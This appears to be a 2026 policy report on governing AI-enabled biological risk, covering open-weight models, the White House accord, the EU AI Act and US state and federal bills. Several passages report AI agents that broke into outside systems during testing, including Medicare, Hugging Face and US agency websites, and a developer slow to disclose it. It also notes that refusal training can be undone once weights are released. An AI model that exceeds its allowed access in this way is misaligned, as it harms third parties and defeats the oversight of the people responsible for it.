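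The Chinese companies did better in a category that includes safety benchmarks and incident handling, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− and Meta got a D−. The panel thought the Chinese companies' grades owed more to China's regulations than to their own initiative. Those regulations require companies to remove unlawful content, retrain models where necessary and report to the authorities, but the institute notes that they do not directly address catastrophic risks.

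Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Both points have some force, and outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But anyone who downloads the weights can choose which controls to use, or use none.

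The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of safeguards helps to show which ones are left after a download, and which exist for specialised biological models:

| Safeguard | Once someone has the weights | In specialised biological models |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Remains, though the model may infer some of what is missing | Increasingly common |
| Training the model to refuse | Further training can undo it | Only a proposal |
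| Filtering and monitoring use | The developer has no way to impose it | Only a proposal |
| Controlling who has access | Too late | Widely used |

A good score on a refusal benchmark is weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for one that people can use only through its developer. Filtering the training data is the most promising option for an open-weight developer, but much of the biology it removes is also useful for making vaccines and understanding disease.

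How much this undermines the leaders' precautions depends on how far behind the unprotected models are. Amodei, who runs a competitor, says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, but he was describing general ability, so the gap in biology could be different. Individual companies may be further behind. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies in April 2026, although it released a new one afterwards.

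If Amodei is right, Chinese developers had models about as capable as Claude Opus 4 sometime between November 2025 and May 2026. Once one of them published the weights of such a model, the filters on Opus 4 could stop only people who did not look for another model. Anthropic's heavier restrictions on Claude Fable 5 limit access to newer abilities, so they should stay useful for longer, but if the same lag holds, Chinese developers will also catch up with that model, which came out in June 2026.

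Trials with human participants can also be published too late. If one finds serious uplift, an open-weight model with the same ability may already be available, and its developer could not withdraw it.

### Specialised biological models

Developers train some AI models mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to predict how biological systems will behave or to design new parts for them. The Seoul commitments don't include these models because they cover only general-purpose ones. The federal reporting requirement that President Trump revoked did cover the largest biological models.

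Design tools are mostly useful to people who already know what to ask for and what to do with the answer, whereas a chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner. The tools are therefore more likely to make a skilled attacker more dangerous than to create new attackers. Beginners could also benefit from them if a general-purpose model learned to operate them for its user. The Frontier Model Forum lists controls on connecting models to such tools among its experimental ideas. Developers of general-purpose models could therefore try to limit this risk, but they could not stop an expert from using the tools directly.

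The leading developers' main safeguards also transfer badly to biological models. A chatbot's filter is designed to detect dangerous requests and explanations in ordinary language, but a biological model's output may be a sequence or a structure. The Frontier Model Forum says that refusals remain a proposal for these models partly because of the difficulty of deciding which outputs are dangerous. Their makers therefore have two main options, restricting access and leaving hazardous data out of training. Both depend on the maker's willingness, and restricting access works only if the maker has not published the model.

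### What a delay of months is worth

Defenders of the leaders' precautions reasonably reply that even if an unprotected model catches up within a year, the delay makes attackers wait and gives governments time to prepare. Each better model the leaders release also starts a new delay, so attackers always have to rely on help that is some months out of date.

The safeguard in the earlier example is worth $1 billion a year to society. If an equally capable model without it appears after six months and every attacker switches, the safeguard will have provided $500 million of value and will provide no more. Four leading developers, each spending $200 million a year, would have spent $400 million on it by then. On these invented figures, the delay is worth more than it costs, even if nobody uses the extra time. But if every equally capable model had the safeguard, it would be worth $5 billion over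 five years, ten times the value of the six-month delay.

The delay is more useful if governments spend it building defences that work no matter which model an attacker used. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to get better at prevention, spotting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source and responding to them. Most of those improvements will probably take at least a year.

DNA screening is the defence with the clearest timetable. If US developers release a well-protected model in December 2026, Amodei's estimate implies that a Chinese model will match its capabilities between June and December 2027. The new federal screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, so it might be in force before the Chinese model appears. A law that also covered privately funded buyers would probably come too late. Even if Congress passed the Senate bill in January 2027, the Commerce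 Department's rules would not be due until January 2028.

The 2025 declarations already offer one example of how governments use such a delay. Anthropic's declaration in May 2025 in effect warned governments that less careful developers would soon have similar models. By Amodei's estimate, governments had until May 2026 at the latest. The federal screening policy came out six months after that.

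## What happens when a developer declines to act

Suppose a US company tests a new model, and the results suggest that it has crossed the company's own threshold for helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Building good filters would take another two months, and a rival is about to launch. The company releases the model on schedule with only its ordinary protections.

No developer is known to have done exactly this. But there are people who could respond if one did, and their position changed somewhat between July 2025, when OpenAI made its first declaration, and December 2026.

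| | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would know | The staff who ran the tests, and anyone they told | The same staff and, at six companies, a board committee and an outside auditor once these are in place |
| Who could object | Staff and directors before the release, outside researchers after it | The same people and, at those six companies, the outside auditor |
| Who could stop the release | The company's own leaders | Still the company's own leaders, unless a judge accepts an untested legal claim |

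### A release in July 2025

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent met its threshold. If it had kept its doubts to itself that July, few outsiders would have had reason to suspect a problem. The federal duty to report test results had ended in January, the EU's duties for developers did not apply until August, and California had not yet passed its law. When xAI launched Grok 4 that month without a safety report, critics could complain that the report was missing but could not tell what the company's tests had found.

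Officials already had general powers over deceptive business practices, and injured people could sue for negligence, but there was little sign that a biological test result would lead either group to act.

### The White House accord

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during testing. President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement. On September 29, some 20 executives and investors came to lunch at the White House, where Trump and six of the guests signed a short document on safety. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive was at the lunch.

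News reports gave the document two names. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names almost certainly refer to the same document, because the reports agree on the date, the six companies and the four layers of checks, and none mentions a second agreement.

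The four layers are:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** These employees check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
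4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Free Press Journal writes that companies "must" establish the layers, while Mascellino writes that they "should". "Should" fits the accord better, since it has no stated penalty and nobody has the job of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but the FBI investigates crimes, and no federal statute makes it a crime to release a capable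 model without filters. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency with the clearest power over what companies tell their customers.

The administration has followed up. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force, presumably the same body, met representatives of the six companies and agreed deadlines for the accord's four central goals, so outsiders can at least ask which company is late. The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety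 Control Deadlines* (2026). They also accepted deadlines for setting up internal controls.

### The same release under the accord

If the imaginary company had signed the accord, it could probably have followed all four layers and still released the model. Its controls would have detected the dangerous ability, its internal team would have confirmed that the tests worked, and the auditor would have agreed. But the accord has no rule about what the company must do next, because it sets no capability threshold and requires no added safeguard when a company reaches one.

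The auditor could argue that the lack of filters is itself a problem the company has to fix. But if the directors disagreed, the accord would give the auditor nowhere else to take the matter. Görgen notes that no public authority receives the reports, and that Zuckerberg described the committee as part of each company's own board.

The accord would still make some difference, because independent directors would receive such a finding in writing. In 2025 a few executives could have kept it to themselves. A director who ignores a written warning about mass casualties risks disgrace and perhaps a shareholder lawsuit, so some boards would probably delay the launch.

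How much the auditor adds depends on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor at any of these levels, but one that hires in four weeks seems more likely to start near the lowest.

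Government testers might not see the developer's model at all. The June 2026 executive order invites companies to share new models, but it selects the models by their cyber capabilities. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order created the basis for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

In the earlier hypothetical example of two competing developers, each stood to gain $300 million a year by skipping a safeguard. The accord changes that choice only if someone would find out that a company had broken it and the damage to the company's reputation would cost it at least as much.

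### Whether the accord is a start or a substitute

The accord's supporters see it as a sensible way to govern a technology that officials do not fully understand. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because the models are so complex. Huang said that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust through safety.

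The accord's best feature is probably that six rivals accepted outside audits in principle without waiting years for a statute. Congress could more easily require audits that companies already undergo, and it could see which kinds had worked. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Amodei seems to have meant it, since Görgen reports that Amodei brought the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks the day before he signed the accord.

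But others treated the job as finished. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Johnson thinks technical progress has made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. An agreement that may one day become law is less useful if it removes the pressure to legislate.

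Görgen mainly objects that the accord gives authority to companies that had just failed to contain their own models. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It notified the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off its published list of incidents. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of two US agencies. These incidents involved hacking, not biology, but they are fairly good evidence that a signatory may be slow to share bad news when it controls the timing.

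Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability," regulation, and a change in the competition between developers. That overstates the case, because some companies have taken voluntary steps, but it is close to true for a company that has already decided to release its model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees the labs would have to create it without the government. The body would be something like the nuclear operators' institute, but AI would have no equivalent of the regulator that could shut a nuclear plant.

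### Consumer protection and the courts

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It can also compel companies to hand over documents and testify, so it could obtain the imaginary company's test results before anyone was hurt. But its staff would first need a reason to ask, and the model could be on sale long before they finished investigating.

Deception would be the simpler charge. If the company had told customers that it always adds safeguards at its threshold, releasing this model without them could make that statement false. A signatory of the accord may therefore face more legal risk than "morally binding" suggests. However, a company that promised nothing has deceived nobody, and one that rewrites its safety framework the week before a launch may also avoid the charge. If the FTC punishes only broken promises, companies will have a reason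 to keep their promises vague.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if the developer made no promise. It would have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. An extra 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year is a terrible risk, but a judge might not accept that the catastrophe is "likely". Even if the FTC won, the company might face little penalty, because a first violation usually leads to an order to change the practice, and the company is fined only if it disobeys the order.

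State attorneys general have similar powers and do not need federal permission to use them. A state could ask a court to block a model because of a biological risk, but before an attack it could not point to any injured residents.

Before a disaster, nonprofits could also ask a judge to block one release, or even to halt all frontier development, under California's laws on unfair business practices. No regulator can order either. But private parties can sue under the state's main unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property through the practice, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The state's attorney general does not have to show such a loss. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire line of research, and might be more willing to issue an order about one model with bad test results.

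Such an order works only while the company controls the model. If the company had published the weights, the judge could punish the company but could not get the weights back.

### Negligence, insurance and government purchasing

A plaintiff normally cannot sue for negligence until an injury has occurred. NTI describes a recent case in which the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company had failed to alert the police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Like the imaginary biological case, this one concerns what a company knew and did not act on. In the biological case, the company's own test results would be the most damaging evidence against it, provided that victims could trace the attack to its model.

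A bad test result should make a company hesitate to release a model, but the prospect of one also gives a careless company a reason not to run the test or not to record the result. Anthropic and OpenAI would find it hard to stop testing after years of publishing results, but a developer that has never published any could stop without many people noticing.

Courts can move faster when the harm is immediate and easy to trace. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm brought a class action under California's computer fraud law after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. The attack was in July and they sued by the end of September, but an outbreak could spread around the world in that time.

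Insurers can act before any harm occurs. NTI explains that they encourage precautions through the price and conditions of cover, so an insurer might refuse to cover a model that had crossed a threshold until the company added filters. But nothing forces an AI developer to buy insurance against a biological attack. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they have no past claims to learn from and because, as NTI points out, an infectious release can keep causing harm without any further action by the laboratory. They may exclude biological attacks from their policies, which would leave the developer's behaviour unchanged.

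The government could use its spending as leverage, as it did for synthetic DNA. Federal agencies could refuse to buy from any developer that released a model despite its own test results, or could require every supplier to pass an outside audit. A company with large federal contracts would take that seriously, but one that sells mainly to the public could ignore it, as could one that believed the government needed its product more than it needed the contract. Federal agencies are also becoming more dependent on AI. On the day of the accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered portal to federal services.

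### Staff who speak out

Each of these measures works better if someone outside the company learns the test result in time. In practice, an employee would probably have to tell them, since staff know the result before the auditor does and before the launch.

According to Görgen's account of a *New York Times* investigation, OpenAI staff warned management months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during testing. They were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The public found out on September 29, more than two months after the attack.

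Going outside the company is riskier, because an employee who passes a test result to an outside evaluator might lose their job. A company does need to control some information, such as the details of a biological test, which could help an attacker. A legal right to report the result to a named official would let the employee raise the alarm without making those details public. California's law on frontier AI gives some employees such protection.

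### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Even if the warning reached the right official, officials might spend weeks arguing about whether it was serious. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, describes how his team avoided this in 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

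He wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Evidence that someone without advanced biological expertise used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models for dangerous help before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for AI systems that design biological material |
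| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled "cloud" laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Panjabi criticises the accord for largely leaving companies to decide what safeguards to use and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Developers' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds as triggers for action. But the developers wrote those triggers and can change them, as Anthropic did weeks before launching Mythos 5. If a government adopted the triggers, companies at least could not change them on their own.

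The proposal needs more detail before a legislator can use it. For bird flu, officials could check hospital data to see whether the trigger had been met. "Evidence" that AI replaced an expert's judgement is much harder to recognise. The large laboratory trial of 2025 was inconclusive enough that one official could read it as a reason to act and another as a reason to wait. A workable trigger would need a number, a deadline and a named person to make the decision.

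Some of the actions also have to come before their triggers, because the triggers may be hard to detect without them. A DNA supplier without tracing tools may not be able to tell that an AI system designed the sequence a customer has ordered. If no one tests a model independently before release, the best evidence that it can replace an expert may stay inside the company. It would therefore make sense to adopt those measures now and use triggers only for more drastic steps, such as blocking a release.

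Under Panjabi's proposal, independent evaluators would have tested the imaginary company's model before launch, so its executives could not have kept the result to themselves. Stopping the release would also require an official with the legal power to act on the evaluators' findings.

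## How binding rules do on the same tests

If the imaginary company sold its model in Europe, the European Commission could order it off the market. The Commission has had that power since August 2, 2026, when it began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. California has had a milder law in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws has yet led to a publicly known penalty over biological risk, so a comparison with voluntary precautions has to rely mainly on what the laws require and what they allow officials to do.

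### The EU's AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order. The Commission can add other models that it considers equally capable. Article 55 requires developers of these models, including those who publish the weights, to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

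Article 55 doesn't mention biological weapons, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that describes one way of complying with the article, does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that signatories must assess at least four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signed at Seoul could leave biology off its list of severe risks, which the Code doesn't allow.

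Much of the rest resembles a voluntary safety framework. The developer writes the framework, sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers, decides how much risk it will accept, and promises to release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time it releases the model, it must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

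*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and that Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part that covers biological risk. Meta avoids much less by staying out of the Code than it would by staying out of a purely voluntary agreement, because Article 55 applies to it anyway. It must show compliance another way, and the Commission has warned companies in that position to expect more requests for information.

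The AI Office can start by demanding documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and require access to the source code. These evaluations can take place before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office can then tell the developer to add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

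In the earlier example of two competing developers, a regulator that caught half of all violations needed fines of more than $600 million to deter them. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, so it could deter a company with turnover above $20 billion. A company with turnover of $1 billion would risk a fine of only $30 million, though it could also lose its European customers if the Commission withdrew the model.

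The AI Office quickly used the first of its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered safety, security and copyright. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall in connection with specific incidents.

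By early December the Commission had announced no recall and no fine. Four months is a short time, but the precedent isn't encouraging. Christoph looks at the Digital Services Act, an EU law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. Its first fine, against the social network X, came in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began. If the AI Office takes as long to decide about a model, the developer will probably have replaced it several times by then.

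The AI Office is also short of staff. Christoph describes the unit responsible for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Even with enough staff, officials would have to work with whatever developers chose to measure. GovAI finds that the rules leave companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. An official who learned that a model had crossed a threshold could then check whether the developer had carried out that response. Some of the recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

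The Act may also miss specialised biological models. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI is slipping through Europe's AI law* points to a mismatch between the Act, which was plainly written with biological risk in mind, and the Commission's guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines' criteria are more than 10²³ operations of training and the ability to generate language, images or video. A model that designs proteins can meet the first criterion but not the second. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that one such model, ESM3, should still fall under the stricter duties. The Commission could settle this by changing its guidelines, without new legislation.

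### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger than the law it ended up with. The bill would have required outside audits and a way of shutting models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to Lawfare, he shared the bill's aim but thought it too sweeping and a poor fit for such a fast-moving technology. He asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the government checks their claims. Newsom signed SB 53, which follows that approach, on September 29, 2025.

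SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way it could do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological weapon. Most of the duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must:

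- publish a safety framework that explains their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they protect unreleased weights;
- follow that framework;
- publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment for each new model by the time they release it, including the results and how far outside testers took part;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

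The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, the imaginary company could not lawfully release its model without publishing a summary of the test results on launch day, when journalists and customers were paying attention. If its framework promised to add filters before release, releasing the model without them would also break the law. This is an improvement on the situation in July 2025, and it may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation. But a fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions.

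The company could also change the framework before the launch, and would have 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, requiring it to publish a change by the day it takes effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough." It adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

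SB 53 does little to restrict such changes. It had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a February 2026 revision, and it did not require the company to keep that promise. A developer could also keep a modest framework for the attorney general and a more ambitious one for the public, and risk a penalty mainly for breaking the modest one. Anthropic has two frameworks, but there is no sign that it has done this for biology.

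California's incident rules have a gap that matters for biosecurity. The theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and by then someone may have been running the stolen model without filters for months. Under the EU's Code, signatories must report stolen weights within five days.

SB 53 had a more limited goal than stopping dangerous releases, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for failing to stop them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in useless rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report treats several basic questions as still open a year after Newsom signed the law, including which companies it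 should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which suggests that the state has so far relied more on trusting developers than on checking their claims.

As the legislature first passed it, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to LawAI. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 only on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment brought the act close to California's law. The amendment removed the general duty to prevent unreasonable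 risk and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended act is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, while California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

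### What the laws took from the voluntary frameworks

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. The law resembles those commitments closely enough that the two can be compared clause by clause.

| Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the AI Office | Publish one |
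| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set capability tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable | Explain how the company sets its thresholds |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable | No equivalent |
| Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
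| No penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

This supports what Amodei told governments in 2023, that voluntary policies could be a prototype for regulation. It also means the laws have the same main weakness as the voluntary system, because the developer still decides how dangerous is too dangerous. Under California's SB 53, for example, a company can comply by setting a high threshold and honestly reporting that its model falls below it. California also left out the most demanding promise made at Seoul.

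In Europe, the Commission could reject such a threshold, because Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risk, not only to follow a policy. A single rejection would show other developers where the limit is. Until then, European developers are in practice about as free to choose their own thresholds as Californian ones.

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws don't seem to think they have solved the problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, they asked the leading companies for a voluntary, independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Their laws are binding, but none of them lets a state slow a developer down.

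### Bills before Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed two ways of letting the federal government see models before the public does. His July 2026 bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that developers would not have needed approval to release the model or been required to fix anything the NSA found. The bill covered any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security or public health (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This definition has an advantage over a computing threshold because it could cover a model that was trained with little computing power but turned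 out to be good at dangerous biology.

Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, goes further. He introduced it with Senator Brian Schatz on September 24. It would require access 45 days before release and create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day.

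The maximum fine for a single violation comes to about $91 million a year. Suppose the imaginary company released its model two months before its filters were ready. At the $300 million a year used earlier, it would gain about $50 million, while the maximum fine for one violation over 60 days would be $15 million. The board would have to find four violations before the fines exceeded the gain. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes an older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems and fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying. Over the same two months, that would be at least $60 million, more than the company's gain. But the bill has been in committee since September 2025.

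On September 29, the day Trump and the companies signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office, and one objection is enough to block such a request. The bill was also only five days old, so the defeat is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner intends to keep trying.

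Cruz isn't against all legislation on the subject. Semafor reported that he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A law like that would do well on the consequence test. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. The following month, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another framework for catastrophic AI risks (covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

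In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have worked on a different design. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers to publish safety reports before deployment and undergo independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the auditors. A violation would cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

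The House draft, unlike SB 53, also addresses how much protection is enough. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in the text from Representative Lori Trahan's office, ties the acceptable level of mitigation to a frontier model's anticipated benefits. This gives an auditor a standard other than the company's own threshold. But a company can nearly always describe large benefits, and an auditor would struggle to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Obernolte followed the draft in July with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose full name refers to independent evaluation and reporting.

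Across the Atlantic, Britain has still not turned its promise of July 2024 into a binding law for these developers.

### Whether a federal law would replace the state ones

The June draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. SB 53 covers both development and deployment, so courts might have to decide how much of it could still be enforced.

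Republicans had already tried to override state AI laws in late 2025, when President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" and his allies looked for a way to add a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill. The attempt failed after Thune warned that it would be controversial (see Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*). Trump then issued an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI. Schatz and other senators have introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force, but the order can make states more cautious about passing new laws.

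There is a reasonable case for a single national standard, because the danger is national and a developer can hardly train one model for California and another for Texas. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, used New York's original bill to argue for a more centralised approach. Mills reports that states passed 131 laws on AI in 2024, up from 49 the year before. Most of those laws, however, cover topics such as deepfakes and hiring. On catastrophic risk, New York copied much of California's law, so the rules companies face differ much less between states than one might expect from the total.

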